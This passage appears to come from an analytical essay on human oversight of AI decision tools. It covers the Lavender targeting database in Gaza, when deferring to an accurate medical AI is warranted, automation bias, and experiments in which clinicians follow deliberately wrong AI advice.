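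The military disputes this. Its April 2024 statement, published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), denies that the military uses any AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. The statement describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and maintains that analysts must examine each target independently. A longer account, updated in October 2026, adds that an authorised officer must approve each target and a commander must decide on the strike (IDF, 2024). It also says that Lavender may not be the sole basis for a target, "regardless of how accurate" it is.

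Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two accounts are partly consistent and that the main question is what analysts do after the machine's first look. The military mostly describes its rules, which soldiers may not have followed, while Abraham's sources describe what they did. But the accounts flatly contradict each other on whether Lavender rates people at all. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems. If analysts did investigate each person independently, and the officers and commanders understood the tool's limits, both the tracking and tracing conditions could be met.

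If Abraham's sources are right, tracking fails by the standards of the law of war. Under that law, it is essential whether a man belongs to an armed group or takes a direct part in the fighting. By their account, about one in ten of the people the system marked did neither. Kozlovski (2024) calculates in *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target* that this would be some 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked. Confirming that a target was male could remove women from the list, but not men marked by mistake. At 20 seconds each, reviewing the whole list would have taken about 206 hours.

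The officer at the screen did not know why the system had chosen a target, so his approval doesn't satisfy the tracing condition. But whoever approved wide use of Lavender may have understood its limits, including the error rate, and accepted responsibility for the results. One such person is enough to satisfy the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven even discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law. They conclude that both conditions hold, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, however wrong, and the commander is clearly to blame.

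By the same reasoning, a deliberate policy of accepting Lavender's errors could count as meaningful human control exercised for a wrong goal. This conclusion depends on taking the commanders' reasons, rather than the law's, as the relevant ones. It helps identify who is responsible, but it poorly describes the position of a man wrongly on the list, whose case nobody examined. Article 36's demand for control over each attack fits his position better.

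Greater accuracy would fix part of the failure. At 99%, the same list would contain about 370 errors instead of 3,700. But accuracy is measured against some definition of a militant, and one of Abraham's sources asked whether that definition covers a former member of Hamas or someone who helps it without pay. Kozlovski argues that even a 100% success rate would not solve this problem, because the data chosen to indicate membership partly determine who counts as a member. Even when a militant is correctly identified, commanders still have to assess whether each strike would do excessive harm to civilians.

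Greater accuracy would help even less with the tracing condition. An officer who cannot see why the system flagged someone understands no more when it is 99% accurate than when it is 90% accurate, and he has less reason to ask why. To meet the condition, he would need access to the evidence and time to examine it, or someone above him would have to know what the system leaves out and take responsibility for relying on it.

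## When deferring to an accurate prediction is warranted

Two doctors may both defer to a sepsis predictor every time, adopting its answer in place of their own judgment. One does so because she has checked its record, the other out of habit. Only the first doctor's deference is warranted, because she has good evidence that the system is more reliable than she is at predicting sepsis. That evidence also lets her decide what to do when her judgment differs from the prediction.

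### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose a fever is equally likely to come from flu or sepsis. The system identifies the cause correctly 95% of the time and the doctor 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely than usual to be wrong about the patients the system gets wrong. Among 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 760 | 40 |
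| Doctor wrong | 190 | 10 |

The system and the doctor disagree about 230 patients. The system is right in 190 of these cases and the doctor in 40, so the system is right in about 83% of their disagreements. If the system were right 99% of the time overall, it would be right in about 96% of them.

The doctor's ordinary opinion is therefore never enough to make her answer more likely to be right than the system's when they disagree. If she follows the system for everyone, she gets 950 patients right. If she overrides it in a random quarter of their disagreements, she gains 10 correct answers and loses about 48, and her accuracy falls to 91%. With these two accuracy rates, the system is right in at least 80% of disagreements, whether or not its errors are independent of hers.

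To reverse the system's answer, a clinician needs evidence stronger than the odds that the system is right, which are 19 to 1 at 95% accuracy and 99 to 1 at 99%. Suppose that for 100 of 1,000 patients she notices something that makes her right 99% of the time. She would disagree with the 95% system about roughly six of those 100 patients and be right about five of them, so overriding it for those six would raise the number of correct answers from 950 to 954. If the system were right 99% of the time, overriding it on the same evidence would not improve the total on average.

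But it can be right to act on the less likely answer. The doctor who treats above a 10% risk would not treat based only on the system's prediction of flu, which leaves a 5% risk of sepsis. If she also suspects sepsis herself, the risk rises to 4 in 23, or 17%, which is enough for her to treat but not for her colleague with the 40% threshold. Her suspicion can therefore change her decision even though flu remains more likely. Once the system's accuracy passes about 97%, her suspicion no longer raises the risk above 10%, so it no longer changes her decision.

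### What the doctor adds

Evidence strong enough to overturn a very accurate system will usually be private information, meaning relevant facts that the decision-maker has and the system lacks. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a way to measure its worth. Let L₀ be the average loss of someone who has to choose without any information about the case. The value of a signal S is the most that S could reduce this loss if the person used it perfectly:

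v(S) = L₀ − (lowest average loss achievable with S).

For someone who already has information H, the AI's signal A has the marginal value

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

In the example with 1,000 patients, let each wrong answer count as a loss of 1. A guess is wrong half the time, so the average loss from guessing, L₀, is 0.5. Using the doctor's opinion reduces this loss by 0.3, and using the system's answer reduces it by 0.45. Using both also reduces it by 0.45, because the doctor can do no better than follow the system. The system therefore adds 0.15 to the reduction from her opinion alone, while her opinion adds nothing to the reduction from the system alone. If she had the strong evidence about one patient in ten, she would add 0.004.

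The result can be very different for rare diseases. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in 1,000 has a disease. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases, each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people, and draw on different evidence. If only one has been consulted and flags the patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient, it is 83.1%. The two signals are valuable together, even though each may be nearly worthless alone because it doesn't justify treatment.

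The doctor's opinion can affect a patient's treatment here even if the AI is far more accurate than she is. Suppose the AI detects 99% of cases and raises a false alarm for only 0.1% of healthy people, so that it is right 99.9% of the time. Because the disease is so rare, about half of the AI's alarms are still false. If the doctor also suspects the disease, the chance that a patient flagged by the AI has it rises to about 99%, and if she does not, it falls to 23%.

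### Counting the same evidence twice

These examples assume that the doctor and the AI work from different evidence, but often they share it. Suppose a blood result is four times as common in patients with sepsis as in patients with flu. If the two illnesses were equally likely beforehand, the result makes the chance of sepsis 80%. A doctor who reads the result, then sees an AI prediction based only on that result, may treat the prediction as confirmation. She would then multiply 4 by 4 and get odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Amin and colleagues call treating shared evidence as independent "correlation neglect".

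In the model, the doctor and the AI each average some of the clues about a case. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. A source's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so a higher number means a better source. The table gives the thresholds, calculated from the model's formulas, for a doctor who neglects the overlap. It assumes that her own information and the background knowledge about such cases each have a precision of 1.

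| Overlap | AI advice improves on the doctor alone | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | at any AI precision | above 1.55 |
| 67% | above 0.68 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | never before the AI alone is better | above 1.00 |

When the overlap is 67%, an AI with a precision below 0.68 makes the doctor's decisions worse, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. Between 0.68 and 1.10, the doctor and the AI do better together than either does alone (complementarity). Above 1.10, the AI does better without the doctor (automation). When the overlap is 85%, no level of precision produces complementarity.

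Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better option if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not. The second condition is essential because, in their model, a person who allows perfectly for the overlap between their own information and the AI's always improves on the AI alone. With an overlap of 67% and an AI precision of 1.3, the average squared error is 0.50 for the doctor alone, 0.46 for a doctor who double-counts the shared information, and 0.435 for the AI alone. A doctor who allowed for the overlap perfectly would have an error of 0.427, less than 2% below the AI's. To improve people's use of AI, Amin and colleagues suggest training, interfaces that separate new information from old, and AI systems built to predict what people miss.

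The result also depends on the clues being normally distributed, the doctor knowing how precise each source is, and the AI having access to a fixed pool of clues. New sensors or changes in how doctors spend their time could alter the overlap between the AI's clues and the doctor's. The fixed pool also limits how accurate the AI can get, so it would never overtake the doctor if her own information were more informative than everything in that pool.

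"Automation" in this model means only that the AI's answers have the smallest average error. A doctor who keeps the right to decide but always adopts those answers has the same average error. The result therefore gives her a reason to defer to the AI, but it doesn't justify taking away her authority.

### When nobody knows who is right when

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that a doctor who overrides the system only when she is very sure can still run into these problems, even if her confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose she is 95% sure of sepsis in each of 100 patients, and 95 of them have it. If the system predicted flu for only the five who do not, every override she makes in this group is wrong, although her 95% confidence was accurate for the group as a whole.

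Peng and colleagues' theorem covers any fixed rule for turning two or more parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. Any such rule that never does worse than the least accurate party must in effect always follow the same party, except when another party is completely certain, since a calibrated party who is certain is never wrong. The researchers take this to support an arrangement in which one party decides and the other corrects only obvious mistakes.

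The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every possible situation. A particular hospital may do better if its records show which patients the doctor and the system each judge well. A doctor who is 95% sure may have good reason to override the system if she has such records, but without them she cannot tell whether her confidence is still reliable once the system has disagreed.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a forecaster who does not know how good the AI is. She can easily compare its forecasts with her own, but finding out what happened is hard. They show that she can still be sure of benefiting from the AI if its forecasts track the truth to some minimum degree and its errors tend to run opposite to hers. For example, if she tends to overestimate a river's level when the AI underestimates it, moving her forecast slightly toward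 the AI's will help on average. If they tend to overestimate it together, she cannot be sure which way to move.

Positively correlated errors rule out this guarantee unless

γ < δ × (share of the variance in her forecasts that is noise).

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that she considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If δ is 0.5, γ has to be below 0.1 when 20% of the variance in her forecasts is noise, but only below 0.3 when 60% is noise. A good forecaster therefore has to rule out smaller error covariances than a poor one before she uses the AI at all.

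Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events that included 7,383 human forecasts, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 under the basic prompt. On predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. They also tried prompts that asked the models to reason differently from people or to correct human errors, but only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. In that case, combining the human and model forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. Newer models may make different errors.

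This uncertainty matters less for an AI with a long, well-checked record. If the forecaster knows how her forecasts and the AI's relate to the truth, she can gain from any new information the AI provides, even if their errors are positively correlated. But shared errors limit what she can add to a very accurate AI, since she will seldom be right when it is wrong.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

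Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons once they have found a better judge. Joseph Raz held that a legitimate authority's orders pre-empt, or replace, some of a person's own reasons. McMyler (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* that Raz's normal test of legitimacy is whether people comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz later extended the idea to expert advice. Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in general, arguing that an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons on the question rather than simply adding to them.

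The argument for replacing one's own judgment with an adviser's depends on the adviser's track record. If the adviser is more reliable, any compromise between the two judgments may reduce accuracy, as it did for the doctor who overrode the system in a quarter of their disagreements.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that replacement is riskier with AI than with human experts. An AI may show no hesitation when it is wrong, and its users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. If it gives no explanation, a doctor who drops her own reasons has nothing to put in their place. Lange proposes that people accept the advice of a proven system by default and withhold or reconsider their deference on any of these grounds:

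- The question falls outside the system's validated domain, for example because the patient is a child and the hospital tested the system only on adults.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as a recent journey missing from the patient's record.

Lange calls this a total evidence view because the person weighs the AI's answer alongside their own reasons instead of replacing those reasons with it. But when none of his four grounds applies, the user defers, which in practice looks much like replacement. The fourth ground also doesn't specify how strong the new reason has to be. Suppose the 95% system predicts flu, but the doctor sees a sign, absent from its data, that is ten times as common with sepsis as with flu. The chance of sepsis is then 10 in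 29, or 34%. Flu is still more likely, but a doctor who treats sepsis when its chance is above 10% would still treat it.

In the example with 1,000 patients, a doctor who replaces her own view with the system's will be 95% confident in every answer. If she weighs both views instead, she will be about 99% confident when they agree and 83% confident when they disagree. Either way, she would name the same illness for every patient, but she may treat different patients. For example, if she treats for sepsis whenever its probability is at least 10%, and she suspects sepsis when the system predicts flu, she will treat for sepsis only if she weighs both views.

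*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that replacement is especially problematic when the person already agrees with the authority. The figures support this if the doctor reached her view from separate evidence, because she would be discarding a real confirmation. If she relied on the same blood result as the system, replacement keeps her from counting it twice. Which policy works better therefore depends on how much their evidence overlaps, and to judge that she has to know what information the system used.

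Adopting a prediction also differs from obeying an order. McMyler gives the example of someone who copies a neighbour's gardening techniques. The neighbour has no authority over him, because the neighbour has not told him to do anything. By the same reasoning, a doctor who adopts an estimate of 25% is using it as evidence, and the software has no authority over her. If a hospital rule required her to follow the estimate, she would be obeying the hospital.

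Lange believes that few current systems meet the standard for default deference, which includes sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when one of the four grounds applies. Narrow medical imaging tools come close if they have passed rigorous clinical tests. *Human-controllable AI* sets similar conditions for rational trust: accuracy verified over long use, stable behaviour and prompt warnings when the system reaches its limits. Lange sees the need for somebody to recognise the exceptions as a reason for human control that does not depend on morality or politics.

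### Control over the policy and control over the case

If deference is warranted for nearly every patient, a doctor may go a whole year without overriding the system. Someone may still control the outcomes. Suppose the hospital's medical director chose the system after comparing its record with those of its rivals. She reviews its results every three months and would withdraw it if its errors doubled. She doesn't control each case, but she controls the policy of deferring, and her judgment affects every patient's treatment because she would have chosen a different system, or none, if this one's record had been worse.

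*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, shows how a hospital might divide that oversight among its staff. A radiologist overrides a single wrong result and reports the pattern, a governance committee limits the system to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it if necessary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes people who approve each decision as "in the loop" and people who set objectives and review overall performance as "over the loop". People over the loop can cover far more cases, but they detect harm to individuals late. The book therefore recommends that people still approve each decision when the stakes are high or vulnerable groups are affected.

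A good policy can still lead to worse results in particular cases. In the example with 1,000 patients, the doctor who always defers avoids 190 mistakes she would have made alone and makes 40 she would have avoided. She has good reason to accept that trade, but she cannot tell in advance which patients are among the 40. If one of them asks who controlled the diagnosis, pointing to the director's quarterly review would be a poor answer.

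A more serious objection is that the director controls the policy only if she can notice when the system gets worse. Suppose its accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. If she learns the true diagnosis of 200 patients, she should find about 20 errors instead of 10, which is unlikely to be chance. If she sees only how often doctors disagree with the system, she would see that rate rise from 23% to 26%, and she would need around 2,000 patients for equally strong evidence. If doctors have stopped forming their own opinions, she can't use the disagreement rate to detect the decline.

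A decline is harder to detect when the system is more accurate. A fall from 99% to 98% also doubles the errors, but she now needs about 1,000 confirmed diagnoses to detect it as clearly as she detected the earlier fall with 200. The disagreement rate rises only from 20.6% to 21.2%. These figures assume that she checks carefully, but people who rely on automation are often slow to notice a decline.

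The correct answer may also be hard to establish. A feverish patient who recovers after receiving antibiotics may have had sepsis, or may have had flu and would have recovered anyway. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that measures of how well a person and an AI perform together require known outcomes, so they describe past cases and cannot settle the present one. Researchers also know little about how well that performance holds up when developers update the AI or its users change. A director who wants to keep control over the policy therefore has to pay for follow-up tests on a sample of patients, including some for whom doctor and system agreed, and restart the count after each major update.

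## Automation bias and how it differs from warranted deference

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume that no alert means no problem, without giving contrary evidence due weight. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something the system did not flag. Suppose a sepsis predictor reports a low risk for a patient who is confused and has falling blood pressure. A doctor who notices both signs but sends him home anyway makes an error of commission. If the predictor sounds an alarm only when the risk is high, a nurse who hears no alarm may never check his blood pressure, which is an error of omission. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described the bias in aviation and later documented it among clinicians who use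 decision software.

Complacency is a related failing in which people check an automated system less than they should. It does no harm until the system makes a mistake. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. An anchored doctor may move only part of the way towards the AI's answer. For example, she might put a patient's risk at 25% after seeing an AI estimate of 40%, when she would have said 10% on her own. That shift may be too large or too small, depending on how good the system is.

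### Telling bias from warranted deference

How often a doctor accepts a system's answers doesn't show whether she has automation bias. Suppose a system is right about 1,900 of 2,000 patients, and two doctors each accept 1,900 of its answers, or 95%. The first accepts 1,880 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so she rejects 80 of the 100 wrong answers. The second accepts 95% of the right answers (1,805) and 95% of the wrong ones (95), so he rejects only five wrong answers.

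A better test is whether people accept the advice less often when it is wrong or when the system gets worse. But a doctor can accept a wrong answer without bias if she had no evidence against it. A doctor who always follows a 95% accurate system will accept all its mistakes, and she may still be right to follow it. So it helps to know what she would have concluded without the advice. If she does worse with the system than alone, she had useful evidence and gave it too little weight. Even then, she may have had good reason to believe the system was working normally. Her deference stops being warranted once she has enough evidence that it isn't.

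### Why accuracy feeds the bias

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, traces both failings to how people divide their attention. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has several tasks at once, one of which is to check an automated system.
2. The system has worked well so far, so the person gives more attention to the other tasks.
3. Nothing bad happens, because the system is usually right, and the person checks even less the next time.
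4. When the system fails, the person does not look at the evidence against it, or looks at it without taking it in.

Noticing a failure can make a person more careful again, but someone who has stopped paying attention may not notice one. Vinas, Blanco and Matute found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices.

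Greater accuracy strengthens this process. A doctor who reviews 20 cases a day with a 90% accurate system meets, on average, two errors a day. With a 99.5% accurate system, she meets an average of one every ten working days, and there is a 37% chance that she meets none in any given ten days. She therefore gets almost no practice at recognising the more accurate system's errors. Skipping a check saves her time and almost never causes her to miss an error.

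Skipping checks can also be sensible. Suppose an AI system is wrong once in 200 cases, and a careful three-minute check reveals half of its errors. A doctor then needs an average of 400 checks, or 20 hours, to catch one mistake. That may be worth it if the mistake is a missed case of sepsis, but hardly if it is an unnecessary vitamin test. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that hospitals often introduce AI tools to reduce clinicians' mental workload, and that clinicians may have to review the output less carefully to get that benefit. Reduced checking becomes complacency when it no longer depends on how serious an error would be or how well the system is performing.

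### Heart sounds from a failing system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl et al., 2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI system gets worse. The 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the sound and its visual display also came from different recordings, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

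Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants gave the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time, though they would have made some of those mistakes without it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

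Half the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and hope that people who have already formed a view will be harder to sway. Cognitive forcing did not help here, and in the last block, the participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

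These first judgments also show how accurate participants were alone. Their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly over the four blocks, but in the last three blocks they were less accurate with the AI than without it. They had evidence that the advice was wrong and gave that evidence too little weight. They did reject some bad advice, since they were more accurate than the AI in those blocks. In the first block they made the opposite mistake and rejected too many correct recommendations. Their accuracy was 81%, while following every recommendation would have given them 90%.

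The system's record of 96% accuracy is a good defence of the participants' trust in the early blocks but a weaker one later. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone, and her errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is 96% accurate, she should disagree with it on about 2 in 10 recordings. Over the second and third blocks, she would disagree on about 9 of 20, and the chance of at least that many disagreements with a 96% accurate system is about 2%. In the last block, she would disagree on about 8 of 10, and the chance of that with such a system is less than 1 in 5,000.

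But a physician who keeps disagreeing with a system she believes to be excellent can't tell from the disagreement alone who is wrong, and she may decide that she is bad at judging heart sounds. Some participants may have done this. In the group that judged first, participants' confidence in their unaided judgments fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though the accuracy of those judgments had not fallen. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question themselves rather than the system.

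The trial was unusual in that participants had only a recording and a few facts about each patient, and the AI went from good to useless within 40 cases. The mismatch between sound and picture coincided with the drop to 0%, so the researchers cannot separate their effects. In a hospital, the decline would probably be slower and harder to see, and doctors would have less time to look for it.

### How far wrong advice moves an expert

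In the heart-sound trial, participants had to accept or reject a simple answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied numerical estimates, which an AI can partly influence. In the study, 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated the percentages for the same images again while seeing an AI's predictions. The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about half of the images. For half of the images in each round, the experts had only ten seconds.

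The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumor cells that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after receiving wrong advice. In another 29, an expert corrected a wrong answer after receiving correct advice. Switching from right to wrong on bad advice was possible only when the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, so the rate among those assessments must have been higher than 7%.

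The AI still reduced the mean error in the experts' estimates, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Many estimates can improve slightly even if some changes near the 25% line are harmful.

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues used the weight of advice,

ω = (F − I) / (A − I),

where I is the initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. The experts' average, on a version of the measure that always lies between 0 and 1, was 0.51. A weight near 0.5 is reasonable for independent advice that is about as good as one's own estimate. But the experts also moved towards the AI's prediction when it was poor, although they moved less. By the test of whether acceptance falls with the quality of the advice, they did adjust, but not enough.

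After wrong advice, experts changed a correct answer to a wrong one 19 times with time pressure and 19 times without it. The resulting estimates were worse under time pressure, with a mean error of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. Some of these 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because an expert who estimates the same image twice can land on different sides of 25% by chance. No group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

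*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82% and 46% of the time. Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

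In a study at Ohio State University, the evidence against an AI's prediction appeared on the same screen as the prediction. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients and rated their concern about an approaching emergency from 0 to 10. Everyone saw vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's percentage prediction, AI notes on the relevant data, both or neither.

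The study included cases in which the AI did well, moderately and badly. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports that more accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, even if the notes did not support the prediction. The notes had little effect, and participants mostly followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. These percentages measure changes in how well participants' concern matched the patients' condition, not how many emergencies a nurse would miss on a ward.

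### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A doctor who admits to not knowing the answer can order another test or ask a colleague. AI advice may make people less willing to admit this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in text online, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

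In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI could choose whether to consult it. In the last, Study 4, its answer appeared automatically. In three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, with payment | AI, with payment |
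|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, participants with AI answered more questions but got only 9% right, compared with 28% for those without it. In Study 2, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100.

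Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the tool was unreliable, but the participants did not know that. Someone who has found AI useful for film trivia has some reason to expect it to know the color of a turtle. The effect of payment is better evidence of bias. In Study 3, participants with AI got 11% right without payment and 16% with payment, although the advice was the same. Evidently they could sometimes do better than the advice, but did not try to without payment. It is also unknown whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers to the same degree. If it does, people's failure to say "I don't know" would matter mainly on the few questions the AI gets wrong.

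### What reduces the bias

Paying people for accuracy made them consult the AI less often and answer more accurately, but it did little to restore their doubt. In Study 3, paid participants with AI declined 8% of the questions, while those without AI declined 41%. Larger rewards might do more. Outside the laboratory, however, incentives can favour deference, as with NarxCare's opioid risk scores. Doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research reported in Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

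Another approach is to teach people how often and where a system fails. A single accuracy figure does this poorly. The 96% in the heart-sound trial was measured at validation, and nobody could have predicted from it what happened afterwards. Longer training has limits too. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. A more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, examined 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to spot its errors. Half received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The newsletter AI-Rx concludes that such training does not prevent the bias. That seems right, but since all the physicians had the training, the trial cannot show how much worse they would have done without it.

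Explanations failed in the Ohio State study, even though participants could have used the AI's notes to see that its prediction was wrong. Judging a case before seeing the AI's prediction failed in the heart-sound trial, but it preserves the independent opinions a hospital needs to detect a decline in the AI's accuracy from the disagreement rate. Over 200 pooled cases, physicians who are right 80% of the time alone would disagree with a 96% accurate system about 45 times and with a 60% accurate one about 88 times. An individual doctor with ten cases could easily miss that change. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction. They add that judging first may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes some time.

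### Planted errors and rare ones

All these experiments exposed people to far more errors than a very accurate system would make, so they arguably overstate the harm. The AI was wrong in half of the heart-sound cases, in 30% of the later mammograms and in nearly all the answers about films. When very experienced radiologists received a wrong suggestion, their accuracy was about 37 percentage points lower than when they received a right one. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, that gap lowers their overall accuracy by 11 points compared with perfect advice, but if 0.5% are wrong, the loss is less than 0.2 points. Even if the radiologists never caught a wrong suggestion, the loss at that 0.5% error rate would be only about 0.4 points.

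The calculation is correct, but it counts every error equally. Suppose a system that is 99.5% accurate reads 100,000 scans and makes 500 errors. Of these, 490 lead to an unnecessary repeat scan and ten are missed cancers, each of which does as much harm as 500 repeat scans. The ten missed cancers account for 91% of the harm. A reviewer who caught half of them would prevent 46% of the harm while changing only five results in 100,000, too few to noticeably affect overall accuracy.

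Errors may also cluster. Suppose a system reads 2,000 scans a week at 99.5% accuracy, except for one week when a faulty update reduces its accuracy to 60%. It makes 800 errors in that week and 510 in the other 51 weeks of the year. Experiments with planted errors are a fairly good guide to the week after the update, though a poor guide to an ordinary week. This is why Morey and colleagues want hospitals to test people and AI together on cases where the AI does badly as well as cases where it does well.

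The experiments may understate the share of errors that people miss when a system is highly accurate. A researcher would need 2,000 cases per participant to show each one ten natural errors from a 99.5% accurate system, so researchers plant errors instead. Participants who encounter an error every few cases have more chance to become suspicious than a doctor who encounters one every two weeks. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about attention, the doctor will miss a larger share of the errors than the participants do.

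## Whether the power to override does any work

A doctor who misses many of an AI system's errors can still improve its results, as long as she rarely reverses its correct answers. The more accurate the system, the rarer those mistaken reversals have to be.

### When overrides help

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has sepsis, so that reversing a wrong answer always makes it right. The system is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share h of these errors and wrongly reverses a share f of the correct answers. Without her, a share 1 − e of the answers is right. With her, (1 − e)(1 − f) stay right and another e × h become right, so accuracy changes by

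e × h − (1 − e) × f.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 50% of a system's errors (h) and spoils 2% of its correct answers (f). A 90% accurate system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The reviewer corrects 50 of them and spoils 18 correct answers, which raises accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. A 98% accurate system makes 20 errors. She corrects ten and spoils about 20 correct answers, which lowers accuracy by about one point. Her skill is the same in both cases, but with the more accurate system she has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil.

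Her overrides help only if h/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. This threshold is 9 for a 90% accurate system, 49 at 98% and 199 at 99.5%. A doctor's evidence about a single patient has to beat the same odds before she stops deferring, but here they apply to her overall record. She therefore improves a system only if its accuracy is below h/(h + f), which is about 96% for her. Even a reviewer who caught every error would make a 98% accurate system worse if she reversed more than about 2% of its correct answers.

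The formula treats h and f as fixed, but both can change with the system's accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If so, h falls as errors become rarer, even though it needs to rise.

### How people do with accurate systems

People have often made accurate systems perform worse. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were more accurate than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was more accurate. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are a poor guide to how much worse the results would be with current systems.

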